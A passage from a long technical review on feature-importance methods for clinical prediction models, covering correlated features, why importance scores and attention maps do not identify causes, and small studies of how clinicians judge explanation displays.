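If a feature raises the risk for some patients and lowers it for others, averaging hides its effect. Zhu and Apley therefore also link individual patients' differences into many separate curves and take the variance across them. Linking the differences by size exaggerates importance when the model's predictions are noisy, as a random forest's often are, so they developed a second version that links patients with similar records.

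One test used neural networks trained on 200 cases with two nearly identical features of about equal importance. Over 100 repeats, the scores from unrestricted shuffling were about right on average, but relative to their size they varied two to four times as much as the accumulated-effects scores. In a single run, either feature could have scored far higher than the other.

The method doesn't use outcomes, so it supports a claim about the model rather than the data. It also doesn't correct for dilution, so ten copies of a laboratory value with a weight of 0.1 each would score 0.01 apiece. Diagnosis codes can't change in small steps. Zhu and Apley describe an extension to categorical features, but changing a code from 0 to 1 can still produce an implausible patient record.

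### Correction or understatement?

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation and retraining because unrestricted permutation exaggerates the importance of correlated features. Zhu and Apley reply that understating importance is just as serious. They considered conditional scores so misleading that they left them out of their numerical comparisons.

Their argument is easiest to see with a third feature, x₃, that is independent of the others and has a weight of only 0.5.

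| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted shuffling | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Accumulated local effects | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Drop-and-refit | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The last two methods rank x₃ above x₁, although a change in x₁ moves the prediction twice as far. Zhu and Apley consider this order plainly wrong. But someone who had to give up one of the two measurements should keep x₃, because x₂ can replace most of x₁ and nothing can replace x₃.

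Much of the dispute is therefore about which question to answer. A hospital deciding whether to stop measuring creatinine needs the drop-and-refit score. An engineer who wants to know how much creatinine adds to the deployed network's performance beyond what urea provides needs the conditional score, while accumulated local effects better show how strongly the network's output changes with creatinine. Unrestricted shuffling simulates a software fault that attaches creatinine results to the wrong patients. The network really would receive impossible combinations of values in that case, and the unrestricted score would estimate how much its performance would drop.

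The choice of standard also affects how researchers interpret a result. One of the indices that Borgonovo and colleagues built from accumulated local effects gave the correlated features x₁ and x₂ the same importance as three independent features with equal weights. This is an error by the conditional standard but correct by Zhu and Apley's. Hooker and Mentch used the weights as the correct answer when they criticised unrestricted shuffling. The scores they recommend are also wrong by that standard, but in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that these scores reduce the importance of correlated features relative to their weights.

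However, part of the criticism of unrestricted shuffling holds under either standard. When a random forest ranks x₁ and x₂ above a feature with a larger weight, the ranking results from extrapolation and reflects neither the weights nor the unique information in each feature. Zhu and Apley are also right that a low conditional score doesn't mean that the model ignores a feature, though it is often read that way. The score also may not hold if the correlation changes, for instance at a hospital that orders tests differently.

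### Checking whether a score needs correcting

Unrestricted shuffling can still give accurate scores when features are correlated. In a simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues with 50 features and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, it correctly gave useless features scores of about zero. Foote and Krizanc designed TRIP to test whether shuffling a given feature forces a random forest to extrapolate, so that analysts can use the slower methods only for the features that need them.

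The analyst adds a column of random numbers to the data before training the forest. After shuffling a feature, the analyst runs the altered cases through the forest and measures how far each one is from the training cases in the leaves where it lands. Some distance is normal even when the feature is independent of the others, so the test compares it with the distance after shuffling the random column. A small p-value means that shuffling the feature moves cases unusually far from the training data.

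The p-values were about 0.0001 for two features with a correlation of 0.75, while independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also detected the sine and cosine pair, whose correlation is zero. For a group with a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.75, which is consistent with the slight inflation of that group's scores.

TRIP works poorly with many features, because distances between cases become more alike as the number of features grows. When Foote and Krizanc increased the number from 10 to 250, with 50 to 150 cases, the test increasingly missed the correlated ones. To work around this, they compress the features into a few weighted combinations before training. They reduced 630 genes to seven combinations, but some of the seven were still correlated enough to cast doubt on their scores. The test also depends on the leaves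 of a forest, which a recurrent network doesn't have.

### The range across equally good models

All these scores except drop-and-refit describe one trained model, and another model might predict just as well while relying on different features. Fisher and colleagues deal with this through model class reliance. They take every model of a given kind whose loss is within a small margin ε of a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among them:

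range = [lowest reliance, highest reliance] over all models with loss ≤ reference loss + ε

In the two-feature example, suppose the analyst accepts any linear model with a squared error of up to 0.05, about 1% of the outcome's variance. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 are exactly at the limit, because the error is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and its average square is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 give the same squared error. The unrestricted score for x₁ is 4.35 in the first model and 0.55 in the second, so acceptable models can give scores well above or below the original model's 2.0.

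A low maximum means no good model of that kind relies heavily on the feature, while a high minimum means they all do, which is stronger evidence about the data than any single score. Analysts can also compute the range for conditional reliance.

Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They examined models that reproduced the scores well and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. A hospital could in principle examine a proprietary risk score in the same way, provided that at least one of the models reproducing it relied on the feature being studied as much as the score itself did.

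Computing the range is practical for linear models and some kernel methods, but for neural networks it was an open problem when Fisher and colleagues published in 2019. Training a network with many random seeds and reporting the spread of scores is a rough substitute. It usually understates the range, because ordinary training doesn't search for the extremes.

### What is feasible for a long patient history

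Suppose a recurrent network reads histories containing 300 different codes and takes two hours to train. Drop-and-refit with five seeds per code would take 3,000 hours, or about four months on one machine. Many of the 300 scores would be close to zero because the refitted model can use related codes in place of the dropped one.

Conditional permutation doesn't require retraining the main network, but it needs a realistic replacement for a code's whole history, given the histories of the other 299. Matching is infeasible with that many codes, and methods based on residuals don't suit yes-or-no codes. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider normalizing flows, a type of generative network, a sound way to produce replacement values but impractical because they need so much training data. Knockoffs are at least as demanding. An analyst could instead condition on only a few closely related features,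 as Fisher and colleagues suggest, and accept some unrealistic combinations with the rest.

Accumulated local effects take little compute, requiring two predictions per patient for each input. They suit laboratory values at fixed times better than codes, and they describe how predictions respond to small changes in one measurement rather than to a different course of illness.

None of the experiments in this section used patient histories, so it is unknown how well these methods would work on them. Grouped shuffling has come closer to being tested this way, since Sood shuffled related variables together with their missing-value indicators in an LSTM for intensive care. It is also the most practical starting point. With 300 codes sorted into 20 clinical groups, an analyst can shuffle each group's whole history between patients with records of similar length, without training anything. Refitting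 the network without each group, again with five seeds, would take 200 hours. If shuffling a group greatly reduces performance but refitting without it barely does, the deployed network relies on that group but a retrained network could do without it.

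## Why neither score identifies causes

The corrections for correlated features help an analyst identify which inputs a model uses and which it doesn't need. They don't show what would happen to a patient if a doctor changed one of those inputs. Choi and colleagues nevertheless drew a causal conclusion of this kind from RETAIN.

### Two drugs added to one record

Choi and colleagues added antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants to their example patient's record from day 219. Both kinds of drug are used for the patient's heart rhythm disorder, and both had negative contribution scores. The predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. They wrote that this suggests that "taking proper medications can help the patient" reduce the risk of heart failure.

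But the researchers only edited a record and reran the network; they gave no one a drug. Each prediction reflects how often heart failure followed in training patients with similar records. Patients who received these drugs may have differed in many ways from others with rhythm disorders. For example, their doctors may have caught the disorder early or avoided giving the drugs to frail patients. Either could make the treated group healthier even if the drugs did nothing.

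The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. The researchers selected about one case for every seven controls, so neither figure is a patient's risk in ordinary practice. This sampling roughly preserves the odds ratio (0.84 here), but an odds ratio can be just as confounded as a risk.

A fall in the predicted risk calls for as much caution as a rise. If the risk had risen, cardiologists would have suspected that doctors prescribe more to sicker patients, and few would have concluded that treating a rhythm disorder causes heart failure.

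### A helpful drug that looks dangerous

Confounding by indication can reverse the apparent effect of a drug. Suppose 500 patients have a severe form of a disease and 500 have a mild form. A drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 35% in severe patients and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | On the drug | Deaths | Not on the drug | Deaths |
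|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 140 (35%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 145 (29%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points in both groups, yet users die more often than non-users overall, because most users are severe cases and most non-users are mild cases.

A model that receives the drug code but not severity will predict 29% for users and 16% for non-users. Both predictions are accurate, and a hospital could use them to decide whom to monitor. But a doctor who stopped the drug to lower a patient's risk from 29% to 16% would instead raise it by 5 points.

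If the model were RETAIN and the drug were the only informative code, the raw output would be −1.66 without the drug and −0.90 with it, so the drug's contribution score would be +0.76. This score describes the model correctly, but the drug's actual effect has the opposite sign. The attention map would probably show a tall bar over the visit with the prescription, which would look the same whether the drug helped or harmed.

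The model's AUC would be 0.59. Shuffling the drug code would reduce it to 0.50, so the code's permutation importance would be 0.09, which again does not indicate direction. If the developer then added severity to the inputs, the AUC would rise to 0.705, and shuffling the drug code would lower it only to 0.694. The drug's importance would fall to about an eighth of its previous value, although the drug works as before.

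A score of zero can mislead too. If doctors gave the drug to 58% of severe patients and 42% of mild ones, users and non-users would have almost the same risk, about 22.5%. The drug code would then be of little use to a model without severity, so the code's permutation importance and contribution score would both be about zero, even though the drug lowers every patient's risk by 5 points.

Real records contain some information about severity, such as laboratory values and earlier admissions, so a model trained on them may correct for part of the confounding, but neither score measures how much.

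### The same kind of edit with ten drug effects

*FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) made edits much like RETAIN's on a larger scale. Its model is a transformer that continues a patient's record one event at a time. The researchers used it to continue hospital records from MIMIC-IV with and without a given drug, then compared the results with known pharmacology. They tested ten drug effects, with 500 patients for each.

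Four of the ten differences were in the direction that the drug's mechanism predicts, two matched the circumstances in which doctors use the drug, and four were wrong. Nine of the ten were statistically significant, so significance did not help identify which results were right. It shows only that the model's output changed consistently.

Insulin lowers blood glucose, but adding insulin to the records led the model to generate higher glucose values. Doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is high, and the model had learned that association. The model correctly generated higher glucose when steroids were added and lower potassium when diuretics were added. Someone who tested only those two edits might have concluded that the model had learned how drugs affect the body, and Choi and colleagues tested only one edit of this kind.

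Sainsbury and colleagues also shuffled the events in each patient's earlier record. This halved the steroid and diuretic effects but left the insulin effect about the same. They suggest that the insulin error reflects a general pattern in the training data, while the other two effects depend more on the individual patient. This might lead to a way of detecting confounding, but three drug effects are too few to show that it works.

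### Attention to clinicians' decisions

Kaji, Zech and colleagues found signs of the same problem in attention maps for intensive care stays (*An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, 2019). They trained LSTMs on 56,841 stays from MIMIC-III to predict sepsis, heart attacks and the use of the antibiotic vancomycin on each day of a stay. The AUCs for next-day predictions were 0.876, 0.823 and 0.833, respectively.

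The maps for individual patients highlighted treatments. For a patient with a heart attack, the map highlighted nitroglycerin, which treats heart attacks and chest pain. For a patient with sepsis, it highlighted the antibiotic ceftriaxone and ranitidine, a stomach drug that very ill patients often receive to prevent ulcers. For a patient about to receive vancomycin, the highlighted drugs included another antibiotic and phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure.

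Ranitidine is not a plausible cause of sepsis. Drugs like this predict the outcome because a clinician has already recognised or suspected that the patient is ill. The researchers had removed the most obvious clues, including vancomycin itself from the vancomycin model, but other drugs served as similar clues. They warn that a model based mainly on such inputs "would simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them".

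The maps are only suggestive evidence that the models relied on these drugs. Each variable's weights added up to 1 over the stay, so a large weight shows when that variable counted most. Even a variable the LSTM ignored would have a day with the largest weight. Kaji and colleagues did not test whether removing the drugs changed the predictions. Shuffling all the antibiotics as a group would have been a better test of reliance, but a high score would still not have meant that antibiotics cause sepsis.

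### A normal result at 4 am

Clinicians' decisions also affect when and how often patients have tests. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how well the timing and frequency of tests predict three-year survival, using 272 types of laboratory test and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals.

Merely having a test on record was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which included routine check-up tests such as cholesterol, were associated with better survival. Among the 174 tests whose timing or result improved predictions, timing was the better predictor for 118. Timing means the hour and day of the test and the interval since any earlier test of the same kind.

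For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. In the middle of the night, doctors mostly see sick patients, so having the test at that hour was a worse sign than an abnormal result in the afternoon.

A network that received the time of each test could reasonably rely on it, and permutation importance could rank the hour of a blood test above its result, even though moving the test to the afternoon would not save any patient's life. Agniel and colleagues' figures show that test times carry enough information for a network to exploit. They don't show how much timing would add to a full record, because the models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time.

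*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes one such pattern, a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced it at least partly to more frequent testing of sicker patients.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case in medicine comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below that of the general population.

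Using that rule to decide whom to admit could have kept patients with asthma out of hospital and denied them the care that had kept their risk low. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use the networks with patients because, although they knew how to correct the asthma problem, they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned.

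Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from the original project to train a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable and for a few pairs of variables. The asthma pattern was still there, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw a curve in this kind of model.

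Permutation importance alone would not have exposed the problem. It might have ranked asthma highly, but most doctors would have found that unsurprising and assumed that asthma raised the predicted risk. The contribution score in RETAIN has a sign, so it could have prompted somebody to ask why asthma appeared to protect patients.

### Variables on the causal path

The asthma pattern may even reflect a causal effect. Asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths, so having asthma could have improved a patient's chances of survival under the hospitals' existing policy. But that effect depended on the policy that the model was meant to change.

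Intensive care is a mediator here, a variable through which a cause has its effect. If a model receives both a cause and its mediator, the cause can look unimportant. Suppose high blood pressure leads to heart failure only by damaging the heart muscle. Half of the patients with high blood pressure have this damage, compared with 10% of the others. The risk of heart failure is 40% with the damage and 5% without it. The overall risk is then 22.5% for patients with high blood pressure and 8.5% for the others.

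A model that receives both variables can predict risk from the heart damage alone. Its predictions don't change when an analyst deletes or shuffles the blood pressure code, so permutation importance and the contribution score are both zero. Yet preventing high blood pressure would lower those patients' risk by 14 points. In a patient history, the damage usually appears at a later visit than the high blood pressure, so an attention map will tend to highlight late signs of disease, even when a doctor would have had to act years earlier.

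Changing a variable while holding its mediators fixed gives its direct effect, while letting them respond gives its total effect. The two can have opposite signs. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) shows this with Boston house prices. In the raw data, houses far from the city's employment centres cost more, probably because of factors such as lower crime. When the other attributes are held fixed, houses close to the centres are worth more.

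Repeated treatment makes causes harder to identify. A diuretic lowers a patient's potassium, and the doctor then changes the dose because the potassium is low. Holding the potassium result fixed hides part of the first prescription's effect, but ignoring it leaves the effect of the dose change confounded. Epidemiologists have developed g-methods to handle each treatment decision in turn, which a single importance score for "diuretic" can't do.

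### Common effects of two causes

Two unrelated conditions can also be associated in the data if each makes people more likely to be included in it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have heart disease and 100 have an infection, and that the two are independent, so 10 have both. A hospital admits everyone with either condition and one in ten of the rest.

Of the 100 admitted patients with an infection, 10 have heart disease. Of the 171 without one, 90 (53%) do. Among inpatients, an infection therefore appears to lower the chance of heart disease from 53% to 10%, although it makes no difference in the whole population. Patients without an infection must have been admitted for some other reason, often heart disease.

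A model trained on these inpatients to detect heart disease from the infection code alone would have an AUC of 0.71. Shuffling the code would reduce the AUC to 0.50, so the code would have an importance of 0.21 even though infection has no effect on heart disease. Admission is a common effect of infection and heart disease, which epidemiologists call a collider. MIMIC contains only hospital patients, so any model trained on it may learn associations of this kind.

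Including a collider as an input can cause the same problem. If the model covered all 1,000 people and included admission as a variable, the infection code would again become informative among those admitted. Adding variables to a model therefore doesn't always make its scores a better guide to causes.

Selecting patients by their outcome can also hide real causes. Kaji and colleagues trained their heart attack model only on stays in which a heart attack occurred, because it would not learn anything useful otherwise. Age and a history of heart disease received low attention weights. The researchers explain that such risk factors can't distinguish between patients who have all had heart attacks. The low weight on age is therefore not evidence against age as a cause.

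### When a score does bear on causes

Zhao and Hastie also distinguish a feature's causal importance from its importance to a model's output or accuracy, and they class permutation importance as a measure of importance to accuracy. But they show that a predictive model can support a causal conclusion if the analyst can justify further assumptions.

Their argument starts with partial dependence, a common way of displaying a model. To calculate it for the drug in the earlier example, the analyst sets the drug code to "yes" in every patient's record and averages the predictions, then does the same with "no". In the model that includes severity, the results are

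everybody on the drug: 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 20%

nobody on the drug: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The difference of 5 points is the drug's true effect. Zhao and Hastie point out that this calculation has the same formula as back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for estimating causal effects from observational data:

average outcome if everyone has x = Σ over c of (average outcome among patients with x and c) × P(c)

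In this formula, x is a value of the treatment and c is a value of the other variables, in this case severity. The formula gives a causal effect only if those variables meet the back-door criterion. None of them can be an effect of the treatment, and together they must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Severity meets both conditions in the example because it precedes the drug and is the only reason users and non-users differ. The data must also contain treated and untreated patients at each level of severity, or the model must extrapolate.

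Under these conditions, permutation importance also has a causal meaning. With squared error and a correct model, the drug's score is

chance that a shuffle changes the drug code × effect² = 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125

Without severity, the same calculation uses the misleading difference of 13 points and gives 0.00845. With severity included, the score depends on the size of the real effect but not its sign, and also on how many patients take the drug. An equally effective drug that only 2% of patients took would score about a thirteenth as much. Partial dependence is a better way to measure the effect.

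Attention weights don't gain a similar meaning, because they are positive and depend on the other visits. The contribution score holds the attention fixed, so it also misses part of the change in the prediction. Choi and colleagues compared RETAIN's predictions with and without the drugs, which is closer to the right calculation, but they would still have needed to argue that the rest of the record met the back-door criterion.

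That argument has to come from medical knowledge, because, as *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes, observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the criterion. Some researchers try to learn the causal graph from the records instead. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) does this with two algorithms and ranks features by the strengths of the graph's arrows. But such algorithms commonly assume that no shared cause is missing from the data, which is doubtful when doctors act on things they never record.

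Even when the graph is right, partial dependence can show a narrower effect than the one a doctor has in mind. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that it shows a direct effect, with every other variable left at its original value. In the blood pressure example, the partial dependence curve would be flat. To get the total effect, the analyst would need a causal model of how blood pressure changes the heart.

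### Hypotheses and reliance on care processes

Importance scores can still suggest causes to investigate, as Kaji and colleagues propose for their heatmaps and Zhao and Hastie for partial dependence plots. A surprising variable with a high score may deserve a proper study. Researchers should expect many false leads, because a marker of clinical suspicion can easily outrank a real cause. A low score also doesn't rule out a suspected cause, as the blood pressure example shows.

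The scores are more reliable for testing whether a model relies on care processes, because this is a question about the model and doesn't require a causal graph of the disease. If shuffling test times, order counts and treatment codes as a group greatly lowers accuracy, the model depends on what clinicians have done. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses of how much its predictions depend on measurement patterns.

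Such reliance can be useful. Agniel and colleagues argue that the timing of a test captures a doctor's experience and intuition, which rarely appear elsewhere in the record. That information could help a hospital forecast bed use. In an early warning system, however, relying on it is a serious weakness, because the alarm may sound only after somebody has noticed the problem. It can also make a model less accurate at another hospital, as it seems to have done with LiSep LSTM.

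### What a causal claim would need

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published applied papers have interpreted importance scores as showing which features matter more for the underlying phenomenon. It argues that no standard method supports that interpretation without strong assumptions and a separate, explicit causal model.

Importance scores also can't determine which variables that model should include. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) points out that a confounder has to affect both the treatment and the outcome. A doctor's prescribing habits may strongly predict who gets a drug but affect the outcome only through the drug, and another variable may predict the outcome but have nothing to do with who gets treated.

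To find out whether the two drugs in the RETAIN example prevent heart failure, researchers would first have to specify the drug, the dose and the comparison treatment. The strongest design would randomly assign patients with a new rhythm disorder to the drug or the comparison treatment and count the cases of heart failure in each group. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, including in characteristics that nobody recorded.

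If a trial were impossible, researchers could use health records to imitate one. They would take patients who were eligible for the drug on a given date and had never used it, compare those who started it with those who didn't, and adjust only for what was known before that date, such as blood pressure and heart function. They would not adjust for later visits, because the drug could have affected them. They would also need to work out how strong an unrecorded difference between the groups would have to be to explain the result. A sequence model could help with the adjustment, but the evidence for the drug's effect would depend on the study's design, whatever attention weights or importance scores the model gave the drug.

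## How clinicians read and judge the displays

Clinicians usually have to interpret an attention map or importance ranking without knowing how the software computed it. Researchers have asked clinicians to rate such displays, interviewed them about what they want, and listened while they worked through cases. The studies are small, with one to 24 clinicians each, and few used a model of patient histories.

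### RetainVis, a screen built on RETAIN

*RetainVis* was an attempt to make RETAIN usable by physicians and medical researchers. The team, which included two of RETAIN's developers, wanted these users to be able to see which visits and codes drove a prediction, edit a patient's record and correct the model.

To do this they changed the network as well as the display. They gave it the time since the previous visit in three forms. For a gap of Δ days, these are

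Δ, 1/Δ and 1/ln(e + Δ)

The model encodes a one-week gap between visits as 7, 0.14 and 0.44, and a one-year gap as 365, 0.003 and 0.17. It feeds these numbers only into the recurrent networks that generate α and β. Timing can therefore change how much a code contributes, but a burst of visits has no contribution score of its own.

They also gave the model two embedding tables instead of one. The first feeds the networks that generate the attention weights, and the second supplies the vectors in the weighted sum. If a user thinks that hypertension contributed too little to a patient's risk, the program adjusts only the second table, by reducing

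loss = exp(−contributions to raise + contributions to lower)

Ten to 20 small steps take less than a second and do not change the attention weights. But all patients share the table, so correcting one patient's score also changes what hypertension contributes to every other patient's score.

Users can also add or remove a code, or move a visit to another date. The program then reruns the whole network, so the new prediction includes the effect of any shift in attention.

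The team trained the model on Korean national insurance records. For heart failure, the AUC rose from 0.905 for the original RETAIN to 0.946 without the time gaps and 0.954 with them. For cataract, it rose from 0.959 to 0.975 with or without the time gaps.

The heart failure screen opened with a scatter plot of 5,730 patients that placed those with similar contribution scores close together. Below it, each patient's history appeared as a row of boxes, one per visit, coloured red if the visit raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Hypertension had the largest average contribution of any diagnosis, and bisoprolol, a heart drug, had the largest of any prescription. For cataract, the paper reports only accuracy figures.

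The developers checked the plausibility of the highest-scoring codes against medical knowledge and concluded that the model could identify factors strongly associated with heart failure. Like the drugs in the maps of Kaji and colleagues, bisoprolol may rank highly because a doctor had already found a heart problem.

In a demonstration of the tool, a fictitious analyst called Jane finds a patient who developed heart failure despite a model score of only 0.076. She deletes some injuries and the related painkillers, moves several visits closer together, and tells the program to raise the contributions of hypertension, ischaemic heart disease, bilirubin and aspirin. The score rises to 0.600. Because Jane changed both the record and the model to fit an outcome she already knew, the rise does little to explain why the model missed this patient.

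Two medical experts gave less encouraging feedback. One thought clinicians were unlikely to benefit much from such complex information, because each score is one more thing for a doctor to check. The other found some charts hard to interpret at first sight. Both would have preferred a program that picked out a few points worth discussing, as a colleague might. The developers concluded that the full tool suited researchers and clinicians needed a simpler one. They acknowledged that they had not tested whether any of the full tool's features help users solve problems.

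### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want* (2019), six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were senior and half were residents. The interviewers described an imaginary tool and asked each clinician what they would want to know. In the intensive care version, an alarm warns of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient the clinician had not been worried about.

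The clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction, so that they could compare them with their own judgement and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They expected to see each variable's importance both for the individual patient and across the population. Those in intensive care also wanted to see the change in the patient's condition that had led to the prediction. They asked how certain the model was, and they could accept a less accurate model if the reason for its lower accuracy was clear. Examples of similar patients, which researchers often propose as explanations, did not appeal to them when time was short.

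An attention map and a permutation ranking would together meet part of this request, but neither shows how certain a prediction is. Tonekaboni and colleagues also argue that an explanation should lead to action, such as ordering a test. Highlighting a patient's age is useless if the clinician would do the same for a patient of any age, even if age was important to the model.

They also require explanations to be consistent, meaning that an explanation should change when the prediction changes and should not depend on details of the model's design. They cite Jain and Wallace to warn that attention may not meet this requirement. Madhyastha and Jain found differences between random seeds, which supports the warning.

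The clinicians, who mostly knew the field already, were describing tools they wanted that did not exist. People may ask for things in an interview that they would not use on a ward.

### What a rating measures

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) asked a physician to rate text selected using attention weights. Their convolutional network assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries, using separate attention weights for each code. For each of 100 predicted codes, the physician saw one snippet from each of four methods, without knowing which method had produced it, and selected the snippets that adequately explained why the code was assigned.

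| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 46 | 22 |
| Word matching with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues concluded that attention identifies meaningful explanations. But word matching did about as well, and it doesn't use a prediction model at all. It looks for the four words in the summary that most resemble the official description of the code. Its snippets can't be faithful to the network's computation except by accident, yet the physician liked them as much as the attention snippets. (The comparison slightly favoured word matching, because the researchers left out codes for which it found no match.)

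The question put to the physician had the same limit, because a physician can tell by reading a passage whether it justifies a code, but not whether the network used it. For systolic heart failure, the physician rated a snippet containing "systolic dysfunction" as highly informative and did not select the attention snippet, which described a leaking heart valve. The network may still have relied on that description. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), which studies the same task, sums up the wider dispute in similar terms, saying that explanations from attention may not always be faithful but are often plausible.

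Ratings also depend on how the designer draws the weights. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts sorted 1,000 research abstracts by study type with help from a transformer. The program showed the attention weights as background shading, darker text or bars under the words. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the shading 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness and the bars 1.75, although the weights came from the same network. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4 on average.

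The experts disliked the bars, even though people judge lengths more precisely than shades. A hospital that chose a display by its ratings might therefore pick the one that shows the weights less precisely. The experts saw the displays on abstracts, so their preference might not carry over to a chart of visits, where bars don't interrupt reading.

### Explained treatment advice in intensive care

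In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as each decided how to treat four real patients with sepsis. The clinicians were given advice, with explanations, from a model that sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers deliberately chose moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

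Clinicians saw the first patient without advice, the second with a recommendation in words, the third with a SHAP chart of the five variables that had contributed most, and the fourth with a ranking of alternative treatments. They rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with words alone. Yet they followed it in full about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, and a third of their decisions matched it even when they had not seen it. The versions always came in the same order, so clinicians could have rated the chart more useful partly because they had grown used to the tool.

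In the transcripts, seven of the 24 clinicians never let the advice affect a decision. Twelve accepted parts of it, for example by giving the fluids but delaying the vasopressor, a pattern the researchers call negotiation. Three accepted each recommendation in full or rejected it, and two accepted at least some part every time. Seniority did not seem to predict which pattern a clinician followed. Eleven of the 24 said they would next gather information at the bedside that the model did not have, such as an ultrasound scan.

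The SHAP chart showed why the model had put the patient in a particular group, but not why patients in that group should receive a particular treatment. Two clinicians reasonably wanted to know the reason for the treatment and mistook the chart for an explanation of it. One was surprised that the advice seemed to rest on a change in blood urea nitrogen and tried to guess where it came from. The other could not see why a low value would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

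The researchers disclose that they chose the chart by trying several combinations of model and explanation, including permutation importance, and keeping the one that gave shorter and more "clinically sensible" lists. The clinicians therefore saw explanations already selected for plausibility.

### An attention list for patient histories

The closest study to the subject of recurrent models is *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians in three hospital departments in China. Thirteen worked in nephrology and three in obstetrics, and the group ranged from students and nurses to chief physicians. The nephrology staff estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies.

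AICare processes each patient's visits in both directions with a GRU and scores the variables with attention. Its screen shows a curve of predicted risk over the visits and a list of variables ranked by importance. It also has a page of population trends and a written summary from a language model. Each clinician assessed five patients with this screen and five with a static summary of the record.

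The clinicians rated the usefulness of the risk curve at 83 out of 100 and the importance list at 81. They reported a lower mental workload with AICare than with the static summary, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The static summary had no interactive charts, so the lower workload could come from seeing laboratory trends plotted rather than from the attention scores. Several clinicians found the risk curve cluttered after overlaying a few variables.

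Screen recordings from 12 of the clinicians suggest that experience affects how people use such a list. The nine senior clinicians paged through it about twice as often as the three juniors and hovered over points on the risk curve more than three times as often. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the senior clinicians testing the model's logic while the juniors used the screen to organise their analysis. That fits the interviews, but the recordings covered only three juniors, and frequent hovering may also mean that a chart is hard to read.

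The importance scores run from 0 to 1, so a clinician reading the list has to infer from medical knowledge whether each feature raises or lowers the model's prediction.

### Taking an important variable for a cause

None of these studies measured how often clinicians mistake an important variable for a cause. The best-documented examples of this come from developers. Choi and colleagues drew a conclusion about treatment from two drugs they had added to a record. *RetainVis* encourages similar reasoning. Jane wants to find treatment sequences that affect the onset of heart failure, and the developers suggest inserting a hypothetical visit with treatments to see whether the score falls.

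*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from clinicians. Ten cardiologists and internists each reviewed three patient cases with several kinds of explanation of a risk model, including sentences such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The clinicians rated these sentences 4.2 out of 5 and praised them as actionable guidance for counselling patients.

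A causal statement in the display describes a prediction for an edited record, not the effect of a treatment. The study shows that clinicians welcomed such statements when the display offered them, but it doesn't show that they would infer a cause from a plain ranking. Still, clinicians want explanations they can act on, which gives designers a reason to phrase associations as advice.

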